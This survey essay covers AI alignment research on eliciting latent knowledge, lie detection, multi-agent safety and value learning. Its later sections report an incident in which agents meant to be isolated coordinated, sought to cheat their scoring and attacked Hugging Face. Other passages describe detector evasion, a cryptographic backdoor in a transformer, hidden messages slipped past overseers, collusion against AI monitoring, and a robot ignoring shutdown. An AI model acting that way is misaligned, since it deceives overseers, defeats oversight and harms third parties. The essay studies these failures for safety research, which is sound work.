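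He also worried about explanations that refer to goals. Most people would explain why there is food on supermarket shelves by saying that the staff are competent and want to stock them. Someone could just as naturally say that the AI is competent and wants the vault's cameras to show a diamond, but that is true whether the AI protects the diamond or fakes the footage.

In the discussion that followed, an ARC researcher at first hoped to postpone the problem of empirical regularities, but conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic application could avoid it. In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC gave him a bolder answer. ARC now intends to explain everything that is purely computational and to accept facts without explanation only when they concern the data. If a chess program wins less often after losing its queen, ARC should be able to derive how much less often from the program itself.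 Because the explanation could be about as large as the model, ARC would not need to limit how much of the model it explains, though it would still have to decide which facts about the data to learn.

The new plan is clearer, and ARC could find out sooner if it doesn't work. ARC also promises much more from it than from the old one, based on results about untrained networks. Winer writes that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". According to Matolcsi, ARC's researchers usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success, which Matolcsi would put much lower.

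Cryptography raises another difficulty. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that reading its code reveals nothing more than running it would. ARC's answer is to watch a model during training and record structure as it forms. In 2024 Andis Draguns, Andrew Gritsevskiy of Contramont Research, and colleagues showed that this concern applies to language models by using cryptographic circuits to build a hidden trigger into a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. Even a defender who can read all the weights cannot feasibly find the input that activates the trigger. This is a serious problem for any method that must work in the worst case and examines only the finished model. It is weaker evidence about ordinary models, because people designed the trigger and ordinary training may never produce anything like it.

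Anomaly detection, the part of ARC's plan closest to the original diamond problem, is now mostly on hold. Winer says he can't describe how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. The rest of the plan would estimate how often a model causes a catastrophe, but it needs to be given a definition of "catastrophe". If the definition is that the cameras show an empty stand, the estimate would miss a theft hidden by a photograph of the diamond. Winer considers the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of ARC's work.

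### Looking for truth inside language models

Other researchers took a more practical approach. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which looks for a model's knowledge without using any labels. It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". The model reads both, and a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity, assigns each a probability p of being true. Burns and colleagues first subtract the average activity for each answer, so that the probe cannot simply detect the words "yes" and "no". They then train it to minimize the average over all questions of

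[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The left term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The right term penalizes a probe that avoids contradictions by assigning 50% to every statement. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The probe was about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers, on average across six models and ten datasets. It still worked when misleading prompts made a model answer badly. But the loss does not determine which of the two sides is "true", because a probe that is wrong about everything gets the same loss as one that is always right.

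In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that a probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question. For instance, it could give x⁺ a probability of 1 and x⁻ a probability of 0 whenever the question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse otherwise. In experiments, they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to film reviews, and the probes often sorted the reviews by the added word instead of by whether the reviewer liked the film. When the text mentioned the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tended to find her opinion.

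Contrast-consistent search does not distinguish the translator from the simulator, because what a human viewer would believe is also a consistent yes-or-no property. In 2024, Walter Laurito and colleagues, most of them connected with Cadenza Labs, reduced the distraction by grouping similar activations and normalizing each group separately. They acknowledged that their method does not separate a model's knowledge from its simulation of someone else's.

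### Quirky models

EleutherAI, a non-profit that grew out of an online community of volunteers, ran a project on ELK. Its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that the most common way to find out what a model knows is to ask it in some form, which is of limited use if the answer might be false. To test alternatives, Alex Mallen and colleagues built "quirky" models in 2023. They trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly when the name was Alice, so the researchers knew both the true answer and the false one.

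The best probe trained on Alice's prompts and tested on Bob's recovered 89% of the gap between how well the models' answers tracked the truth for Alice and for Bob. It recovered 75% when the test questions were also harder than the training questions. An anomaly detector distinguished Bob's prompts from Alice's with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

These results are good, but the problem is easier than ELK. The model had learned correct answers for Alice, so the truth was probably still easy to extract when it answered for Bob. People also knew the right answers to all the questions, including the hard ones. Neither would be true of a predictor that represented the world in terms no person had thought of.

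The good score for anomaly detection was not repeated on every task. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors to flag cases that differed substantially from the training environment, using many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked on all of them.

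### Lie detectors and activation oracles

By 2025, much of the practical work addressed the narrower problem of detecting lies. Apollo Research trained probes on a large Llama model's internal activity as it followed instructions to be honest or dishonest, then tested them on cases such as hiding insider trading. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers.

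Using a lie detector in training is riskier. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave studied a setting in which training favours persuasive lies unless the detector catches them. When the training method let models explore many answers, some learned to evade the detector and deceived in more than 85% of cases. A more accurate detector, or a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, produced honest models instead. The breaker in ARC's game would have predicted the failures, but probably not how often the fixes worked.

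Cadenza Labs and colleagues later assembled Liars' Bench, a collection of about 73,000 lies and honest answers from four open models. Existing detectors regularly missed some kinds of lie, especially those a reader could not identify from the conversation alone. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued more generally in 2025 that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception. Without such examples, it is hard to know how good a detector is.

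AI companies also trained models to admit misbehaviour. OpenAI had a version of GPT-5 add a confession to its answers and rewarded the confession only for honesty. Across OpenAI's tests, the model broke the rules and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Confessions can reveal misbehaviour that the model recognizes and a grader can check. They help little in the diamond case, where the grader would have to know about the photograph to judge the confession.

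Activation oracles are the closest thing yet to ARC's reporter. They are language models that take another model's internal activity as input and answer questions about it in English. In late 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles on a mixture of tasks and found that they could reveal facts and harmful tendencies that further training had put into a model, even though the oracles had not been trained on activity from such models. The best oracles beat earlier methods on three of four tests. But researchers train an oracle on questions whose answers they know, so its good scores do not show whether it would report what the model knows or what people would believe when people are wrong. Christiano and colleagues raised the same objection to ARC's reporter in 2021.

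### Where the work went

Practical work on ELK has been absorbed into other subjects. In its 2025 catalogue, Arb Research lists Cundy and Gleave's paper and OpenAI's work on confessions under post-training, and the EleutherAI paper on anomaly detection alongside debate. Anthropic has also compared ways to make dishonest models honest. A search only for organizations or papers with "latent knowledge" in their names would miss most of this work.

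The theoretical half stayed small. ARC's website lists only five full-time researchers, including Christiano, who left for a US government post in 2024 and has returned as executive director. A group at ARC that tested models for dangerous capabilities became the independent organization METR in 2023 and is now much better known than ARC. ARC is still trying to solve a worst-case problem, but it now describes its research as producing formal mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do, which sounds much more like interpretability than like training a truthful reporter.

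The field seems to have kept the goal of finding out what models know but mostly stopped working on the case where nobody can check the answer. Difficulty is a plausible reason, since ARC itself has set aside anomaly detection because it lacked a precise idea of how to do it. ARC has also changed what it asks of outsiders. In 2022 it invited anyone to propose a solution to ELK, and its staff had to look for a counterexample to each entry. In its 2026 contest, run with the competition platform AIcrowd, ARC asks for better estimates of what random networks will output.

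## Multi-agent safety

Multi-agent safety deals with the possibility that models cause harm together even when each one passes its tests. Work on ELK and lie detection aims to make a single model trustworthy.

Suppose two neighbouring farms, A and B, draw water from the same aquifer, and each has an AI system that runs the pumps to earn its owner as much as possible. If both pump lightly, each farm earns £60,000 a year. Heavy pumping earns a farm £10,000 more but lowers the water table, which costs the neighbour £30,000. The table gives Farm A's earnings first, in thousands of pounds.

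| | B pumps lightly | B pumps heavily |
|---|---|---|
| A pumps lightly | 60, 60 | 30, 70 |
| A pumps heavily | 70, 30 | 40, 40 |

If B pumps lightly, A earns £70,000 by pumping heavily and £60,000 by pumping lightly. If B pumps heavily, A earns £40,000 by pumping heavily and £30,000 by pumping lightly. Heavy pumping is better for A in both cases, so a system that faithfully serves A's owner chooses it. B's system does the same, and each farm earns £40,000, though each would have earned £60,000 if both had pumped lightly.

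Neither farmer can fix the problem alone, since one who switched to a more considerate system would earn £30,000 instead of £40,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An inspector who tested either system on its own would find that it did exactly what its owner wanted.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that even capable, well-aligned agents with very similar goals can produce disastrous outcomes. Small errors can add up across a chain of systems, and a group of agents may be able to do things that none of its members can. For example, someone could split a cyberattack into steps and give each step to a different model, so that no model's safeguards stop the attack.

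People have long used contracts and regulators to escape such dilemmas, and the two farmers could agree on a limit. Hammond and colleagues accept that AI could help by proposing compromises or monitoring agreements. But some dilemmas are mild today only because selfish behaviour takes effort. An AI assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, let its user choose one that evening, and cancel the rest. If everyone used an assistant this way, restaurants would have many empty tables.

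### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide failures into three types. Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but choose incompatible ways of reaching it. To demonstrate this, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which require drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which require them to pull over to the left. In simulated traffic, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The training made clashes almost inevitable, although either rule works well when all drivers follow it. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating, except when they have no time to do so.

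Conflict happens when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any of the others. GovSim, a 2024 benchmark, tested how well 15 language models managed a shared resource, such as a lake full of fish. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Later models may do better. The survival rate alone doesn't show whether the models were greedy or just bad at predicting fish stocks. Better forecasting would help with bad predictions, but greater ability could make the effects of greed worse.

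Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. In 2017, many German petrol stations began to use algorithms that adjusted prices in response to competitors and other data. Economists found that adoption raised profit margins by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across all markets with any competition, so drivers paid more. The algorithms probably learned not to undercut each other, and nobody had to program them to collude.

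Collusion could also undermine oversight methods that use one AI system to check another. Debate, for example, works only if the second debater tries to expose the first. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages in ordinary-looking text 26% of the time without an equally capable overseer noticing, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5. Two debaters with that ability could secretly agree not to expose each other. Hammond and colleagues found very little research on how well oversight methods would work against such collusion.

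### Programs that read each other

Software can show a rival exactly how it will decide. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then acts. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), R. Preston McAfee and John Howard showed in the 1980s that reading each other's programs makes cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

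Suppose each farm submits the program "pump lightly if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise pump heavily". Both farms then earn £60,000. If A's owner submits anything else, B's program pumps heavily and A earns at most £40,000, so neither owner gains by changing programs. Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004.

Cooperation that depends on two programs having identical code is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program would end the cooperation, even though the comment has no effect on what the program does. Two companies that wrote their software separately would almost never submit identical code.

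*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaces the comparison of code with a search for proofs. Each program pumps lightly only if it can prove that the other will too. Although each program's choice depends on the other's, Löb's theorem, which makes it hard for an agent to trust its successor, here lets them cooperate. Let P be "both farms pump lightly". If a proof of P exists, each program will find it and pump lightly, which makes P true. The proof system can verify this from the programs' code, so it proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, it then proves P, and both farms pump lightly. The programs don't have to be identical, and neither ever cooperates with an opponent that defects.

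Programs can also simulate each other, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains. If each always simulated the other, neither would finish, so each program has a small probability, say 5%, of cooperating without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what it does. The chain of simulations ends after 20 runs on average, and both programs cooperate. However, a program that always pumps heavily can exploit the other 5% of the time. With three players, each of whom simulates both of the others, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so there would be about 600 simulations at the tenth level alone.

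All of this assumes that each program can read the other's exact code, and that the code a player shows is the code it will run. These assumptions fit modern AI systems poorly, because companies rarely show their models' weights to competitors, and nobody knows how to prove much about a large neural network's behaviour from its weights.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption by giving each program only a probability distribution over what its opponent might be. For example, an agent might know that it faces another model from the same company but not which version. In experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. It also led to more cooperation in a simple model of evolution, where programs that score well become more common.

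Duclaux and colleagues regard this cooperation as a danger when two AI systems are supposed to report each other's misbehaviour. Each system would gain by reporting, but both do better if neither does. The mathematics is the same as for the farms, but here people want the agents to defect by reporting. Letting AI systems read each other's code could therefore prevent conflict between companies but weaken the checks inside each one. A designer would have to decide case by case how much the systems should know about each other.

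### Safe Pareto improvements

Players who can make commitments still have to choose which ones to make. Both farms could pump lightly every year, which gives each £60,000. Or A could pump heavily every other year while B always pumps lightly, which gives A an average of £65,000 and B £45,000. Suitable programs could sustain either arrangement, since both give each farm more than £40,000, but A prefers the second and B the first.

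Disagreement about what would happen without a deal can make a deal impossible. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 points and the second none. The second driver would never choose to concede, since swerving always gives them more points. But if each driver expects the other to swerve, each expects to get 5 points. No deal can give both drivers what they expect, because the most they can share is 8 points.

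Two drivers in a game of Chicken could try to make a crash less harmful, but then both might dare more often. A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem by changing all the payoffs together, so that the players have no reason to behave differently and nobody ends up worse off. The drivers sign a contract, and each then writes "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper. The contract specifies the actions and payments that follow from each pair of choices.

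| What the drivers choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8 points. If both write "dare", a lottery decides whether they crash or both swerve, with a 5/12 chance of a crash. The average result is

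(5/12) × (−9) + (7/12) × 3 = −2

Every payoff under the contract is half the original plus 2.5. This doesn't change which choice is better in any situation or which gambles are worth taking, so the drivers should write down whatever they would have done anyway. They gain from the contract even if they disagree completely about what they would have done.

The safe Pareto improvement method assumes that players can bind themselves jointly before the game and that they never choose an option that is worse than an alternative whatever the other player does. It also assumes that people or AI systems play two games the same way if the games have the same structure, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally. This last assumption seems reasonable for ideal players but less so for language models, whose training data may include thousands of stories about Chicken and none about an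 equivalent game played with slips of paper. It needs testing on real AI agents before anyone relies on a safe Pareto improvement between them.

Safe Pareto improvements don't necessarily require players to read each other's code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* studies commitments that others can check after the game, as a court can check whether someone paid. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) instead uses programs that can read each other's code. These programs work out what their owners' ordinary programs would have done and, if that would be wasteful, switch to a better outcome. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the idea to designers of games, who could sometimes tell that one set of rules is better than another without predicting how people would play under either.

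Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on randomly generated games and found that allowing payments between players made safe Pareto improvements much more common. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract whose payout depends on the game's outcome, such an improvement exists in almost every game where one player's gain is not always another's loss.

### The Hugging Face incident

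In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages on a shared board. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

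Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they looked for another way to get a passing score. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the automated scoring worked. They believed it would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not switched on that check.

This can reasonably be called a single-model failure repeated many times. About 95% of the agents were instances of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Many started looking for ways to cheat before they had met another agent, and they joined the attack although they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks. If one copy of a model is willing to do that, every other copy probably is too.

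However, 700 agents working separately would probably not have got nearly as far. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work traceable to it. Others persuaded agents with little of their budget left to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks but would give the group useful information. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems, most of the others stopped what they were doing. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it.

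METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. It is less sure how much the coordination helped overall, since the agents never found a general way to fool the scoring during the period METR studied. METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts and warns that this may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

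The incident was probably both kinds of failure. The model's tendency to cheat explains why the agents tried to break in, and their communication explains how they mounted a large attack within a few days. It was collusion in Hammond and colleagues' terms, because OpenAI did not want the agents to cooperate at all. The incident is strong evidence that developers can underestimate a model if they test only one copy at a time. It is a poor example of safe systems combining into an unsafe whole, since these agents were not safe individually.

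Duclaux and colleagues find it puzzling that some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. One possible explanation is that an agent facing a near-copy of itself can expect the copy to choose as it does, which gives it a reason to cooperate even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. METR's account suggests simpler reasons. Some agents thought they had already spoiled their chances of passing, so they had little to lose, and many seemed generally inclined to help their peers. One researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

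### Who does the work

Much of the research on multi-agent safety takes place at existing institutions. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that opened in 2021, published Hammond and colleagues' report and employs Hammond as its research director, but it is mainly a funder. Only four of the report's 44 authors list the foundation as an affiliation, while seven list Google DeepMind. Although the author list does not cover the whole field, it shows how easily a funder can bring together many experts who already work elsewhere.

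Vincent Conitzer's group at Carnegie Mellon University, the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, has produced much of the theory. Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld introduced safe Pareto improvements in 2022, and Oesterheld, also at Carnegie Mellon, has kept extending them with co-authors elsewhere. Universities suit this work because game theory already has its own journals, conferences and students. A young game theorist who wants to study AI agents can do so through a PhD, without a new institute.

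The Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague is closer to an independent organization. Its leader, Jan Kulveit, lists Charles University as his affiliation in Hammond and colleagues' report, so ACS also has some features of a university group. ACS is more interested in whole societies than in two-player games. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems replaced them, even if no single system ever tried to take power.

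Softmax, a company with about three staff, is the clearest case of a new organization. Emmett Shear, who co-founded the streaming site Twitch, started it with two colleagues to study how groups of agents could learn to share goals, much as the cells of a body do. Conitzer's approach instead takes the agents' goals as given and changes what they can promise or reveal. If Softmax's approach worked, each of the two pumping systems would learn to serve both farms, though its owner might then wonder whether it was still working for him.

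### The $10 million call

In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation announced a fund of up to $10 million for research on large populations of AI agents that belong to different owners. Its partners were the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the UK research agency ARIA, with support from Google's charitable arm. According to *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, independent researchers, academics and institutions anywhere in the world could apply for up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, depending on the tier. Applications closed on 9 August, and the foundation expected to announce the recipients in autumn 2026.

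The call covers four areas: realistic environments for testing groups of agents; how networks of agents behave and fail; protocols that agents use to establish identity, reputation and commitments; and methods for monitoring and controlling agents in use. The third is closest to program equilibrium and safe Pareto improvements, but it involves stress-testing protocols, which is more practical than most of that theory.

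The fund could pay for ten grants of $1 million or 33 of $300,000. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year including overheads, a $1 million grant would employ five people for one year, about as many as ACS has. That is enough to start a small organization, and independent researchers could apply. But the announcement describes only research and doesn't mention helping anyone found an organization. A new group would have to hire staff and set up its accounts while delivering the research, and would soon need another grant. A professor with a laboratory could add two postdoctoral researchers and begin almost at once. Most of the money will therefore probably go to projects at existing institutions unless the foundation favours new teams.

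## Value-learning theory

Value-learning theory studies how an AI system could learn what its owner wants, and what it would have to assume about people to do so. Most work on multi-agent safety assumes that each system already has this knowledge.

Training a chatbot on human ratings is a practical form of value learning. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. A theorist would ask whether such ratings can show what the raters really want.

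### Inverse reinforcement learning

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the system learns behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and works out the reward function. To do this it needs a behavioural model, meaning a rule that connects what people want with what they do. The simplest rule is that people always choose the best option. A more forgiving rule, Boltzmann rationality, allows mistakes but makes costly ones rarer:

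probability of choosing an option ∝ exp(β × value of the option)

A person with a higher β more reliably chooses the option she values more. Suppose a woman values tea at 2 and coffee at 1. She chooses tea 73% of the time if β is 1 and 95% of the time if β is 3. Someone who sees her choose tea 73% of the time can't tell whether she values it at 2 with a β of 1 or at 3 with a β of ½. This ambiguity does little harm, because a wrong β scales all her preferences by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

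### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two flaws in having a robot watch people and adopt the reward function it infers. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee might conclude that it should want coffee itself, which is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent goal of serving the person. Second, the method assumes people act as efficiently as they would alone, but a person who wants to teach a robot would stop to show it where the spare coffee is.

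Their alternative is now usually called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, so the robot starts with a probability distribution over θ's possible values and learns more from what the human does.

In their example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. If she makes two staples, a robot that assumes she made the items she values most learns only that θ is below 0.5. Its expected value for θ is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth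 50, so she gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

If the person and the robot both play optimally, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, and the robot infers this range from her choice. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what a robot learns from an action depends on the person's whole strategy. For example, the robot should draw a different conclusion from two staples if the person is teaching it than if she is ignoring it.

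Uncertainty also gives the robot a reason to ask. Suppose a gardening robot estimates an 80% chance that its owner would gain £100 from removing an old tree, and a 20% chance that she loves the tree and would lose £200. Felling it without asking is worth £40 on average. Asking first is worth £80, minus perhaps £5 for the interruption. Similarly, the robot should let her switch it off, because her reaching for the switch suggests that it has misunderstood her.

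Critics object that this reason to defer disappears as the robot becomes confident. If it is 99% sure that she wants the tree removed, felling it is worth £97 and asking is worth £94, so it doesn't ask. That is fine if its confidence is justified, but Ryan Carey showed in 2017 that a robot in an assistance game can ignore a command to shut down if its developers made a mistake in its beliefs or its reward function. Defenders can reply that the robot should start with a wide enough range of possibilities that it never becomes confidently wrong. The safety of the game then depends on whether the robot can learn people's values correctly.

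A robot that serves several people has a further problem, because each of them could gain by exaggerating their preferences. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) note that impossibility theorems about voting apply here. They studied a version of the problem in which people first show their preferences by choosing options for themselves. To mislead the robot, a person then has to take an option they like less.

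### The same behaviour from opposite values

An AI needs a way to learn a person's values before it can defer to them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an AI can't infer those values from behaviour alone, however much of it the AI observes.

A person can be modelled as a reward function R, which represents their values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all their biases. A pair fits the observed behaviour π if p(R) = π. For example, at least four pairs fit the behaviour of a customer who watches films until two in the morning.

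| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| To watch late films | Perfectly |
| To avoid late films | As badly as possible, always choosing what she wants least |
| To get more sleep | Fairly well, but she is impulsive at night |
| Nothing in particular | She would watch late films whatever she wanted |

The second explanation is the first with everything reversed, and the same trick works for any explanation. Let −p be the planner that does with any set of values what p would do with the opposite set, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

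(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

For every explanation of a person's behaviour, another with exactly opposite values fits equally well. This has been proved even for an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation doesn't help. An AI that picked the wrong explanation could work to give the person the life they would most dislike.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

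When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Reversing both the planner and the values takes only two minus signs, so an explanation and its opposite are almost equally simple.

Some useless explanations of a person's behaviour are probably simpler than the true one. An explanation consists of a planner and a set of values, and a few lines of code can generate the behaviour by running the planner on the values. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. A useless explanation can get close to this limit by describing everything the person does and adding that they value doing exactly that.

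A true explanation also has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true explanation would include this effect as a bias of a certain strength, while the empty one would count it as a preference. If the true explanation needs 100 more bits than the empty one, a learner that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit will assign it a probability about 10³⁰ times lower.

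The result about opposite values is a theorem that holds for any reasonable programming language, but the claim that the true explanation is longer is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture by showing how complicated judgements of irrationality are, and how much they vary between cultures and even within one person.

### Adding assumptions about people

People guess each other's wishes all the time and often agree about them. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few simple ones would let an AI infer the rest.

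Boltzmann rationality is one candidate assumption about how people's choices relate to their preferences. It says that people choose better options more often than worse ones, which excludes a perverse planner that always picks the worst option. But it treats mistakes as random, so if a customer stays up too late watching films every night, a system using this assumption would infer that she loves late films.

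Researchers have therefore modelled particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the present. This works for biases they know about. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead, but met serious practical difficulties. Another suggestion is that people make good use of limited time and memory, so many apparent mistakes are sensible shortcuts. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this could explain many biases in theory, but object that it would be extremely hard to apply and that it wrongly assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for.

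The customer could also say that she wishes she had gone to bed. To learn from her statement, an AI has to assume that what people say they want is usually informative, although their answers can change with the order of the questions. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text in which people explain themselves and each other, so they would probably guess correctly that she wants more sleep. In practice, an AI is much more likely to confuse a habit with a wish, in cases where people would disagree too, than to conclude that people want the opposite of everything they pursue.

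### When the model of people is slightly wrong

No behavioural model will be exactly right, so it matters how much damage a small error does. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies this for the three most common models: perfect choice, Boltzmann rationality, and a related model that favours some randomness.

Skalse and Abate first asked what would remain unknown if the model were right. Suppose two commuters each have a 50% chance of finding a parking space if they drive to work. One dislikes driving and loses 5 points whether or not she finds a space. The other doesn't mind driving but loses 10 points when there is no space. Each loses 5 points on average by driving, so they make the same choices. If the town then builds a large car park, the first commuter still loses 5 points by driving, but the second loses nothing.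 Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity is harmless as long as the AI acts in the environment where it learned, but that nobody can guarantee good results in a new one.

An observer who is wrong about the chance of finding a space can also badly misjudge what the commuters want. The same is true of an observer who is wrong about how much people discount the future. Suppose next year's pleasures and pains count 90% as much as this year's to a woman who is considering a holiday. It would give her 900 points of pleasure now and a bill next year that costs her 1,000. For her, the total is

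900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0

She is indifferent, and would behave the same way if neither the holiday nor the bill meant anything to her. An observer who thinks she counts next year at 95% would value the same holiday at −50. He then has two very different accounts of her values and can't tell from her behaviour which is right. If the figures were a thousand times larger, she would still be indifferent, but the gap between the accounts would be 50,000. A better estimate of the 90% narrows the gap for any one holiday, but the possible error is still unlimited because her behaviour is consistent with figures of any size.

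Skalse and Abate show that after even a tiny error of either kind, the distance between the inferred and real reward functions can't be guaranteed to be less than 0.5, where 1 is the greatest possible distance. At 0.5, the inferred values have little to do with the real ones. This is a worst case, which they don't claim is typical. Another of their negative results, about small errors in observing behaviour, relies on the case where people are nearly indifferent to everything. The Boltzmann rationality model is also robust to some mistakes, such as a wrong β. They conclude that developers should use inverse reinforcement learning cautiously and check what it has inferred, perhaps against other kinds of evidence.

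### Assistance games in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) introduced a method that needed exponentially less computation and removed the assumption that the human is rational, but most later games still had about ten possible goals or fewer.

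In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player builds a house from a blueprint in Minecraft, and an assistant that can't see the blueprint tries to help. A standard learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost it points. The AssistanceZero algorithm separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts the finished house and the player's next move, and a search procedure adapted from a program for Go and chess uses those predictions to plan.

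With simulated players, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, when a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it broke the rest.

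The experiment also showed that the model of people matters. Simulated players trained only to score well built much faster than real people and predicted people's moves badly. The best ones combined planning with imitation of recordings from just five people.

The result is good evidence that computers can solve large assistance games, but it doesn't test the identifiability problem, because every player had a blueprint and therefore a definite, consistent goal. Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train chatbots in a similar way. One language model would play a user with a task, and another would read the task description and judge whether the assistant had completed it. A chatbot would then gain nothing by fooling the user. But someone would first have to write the description, and it might leave out something the user cares about.

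### Are preferences the right target?

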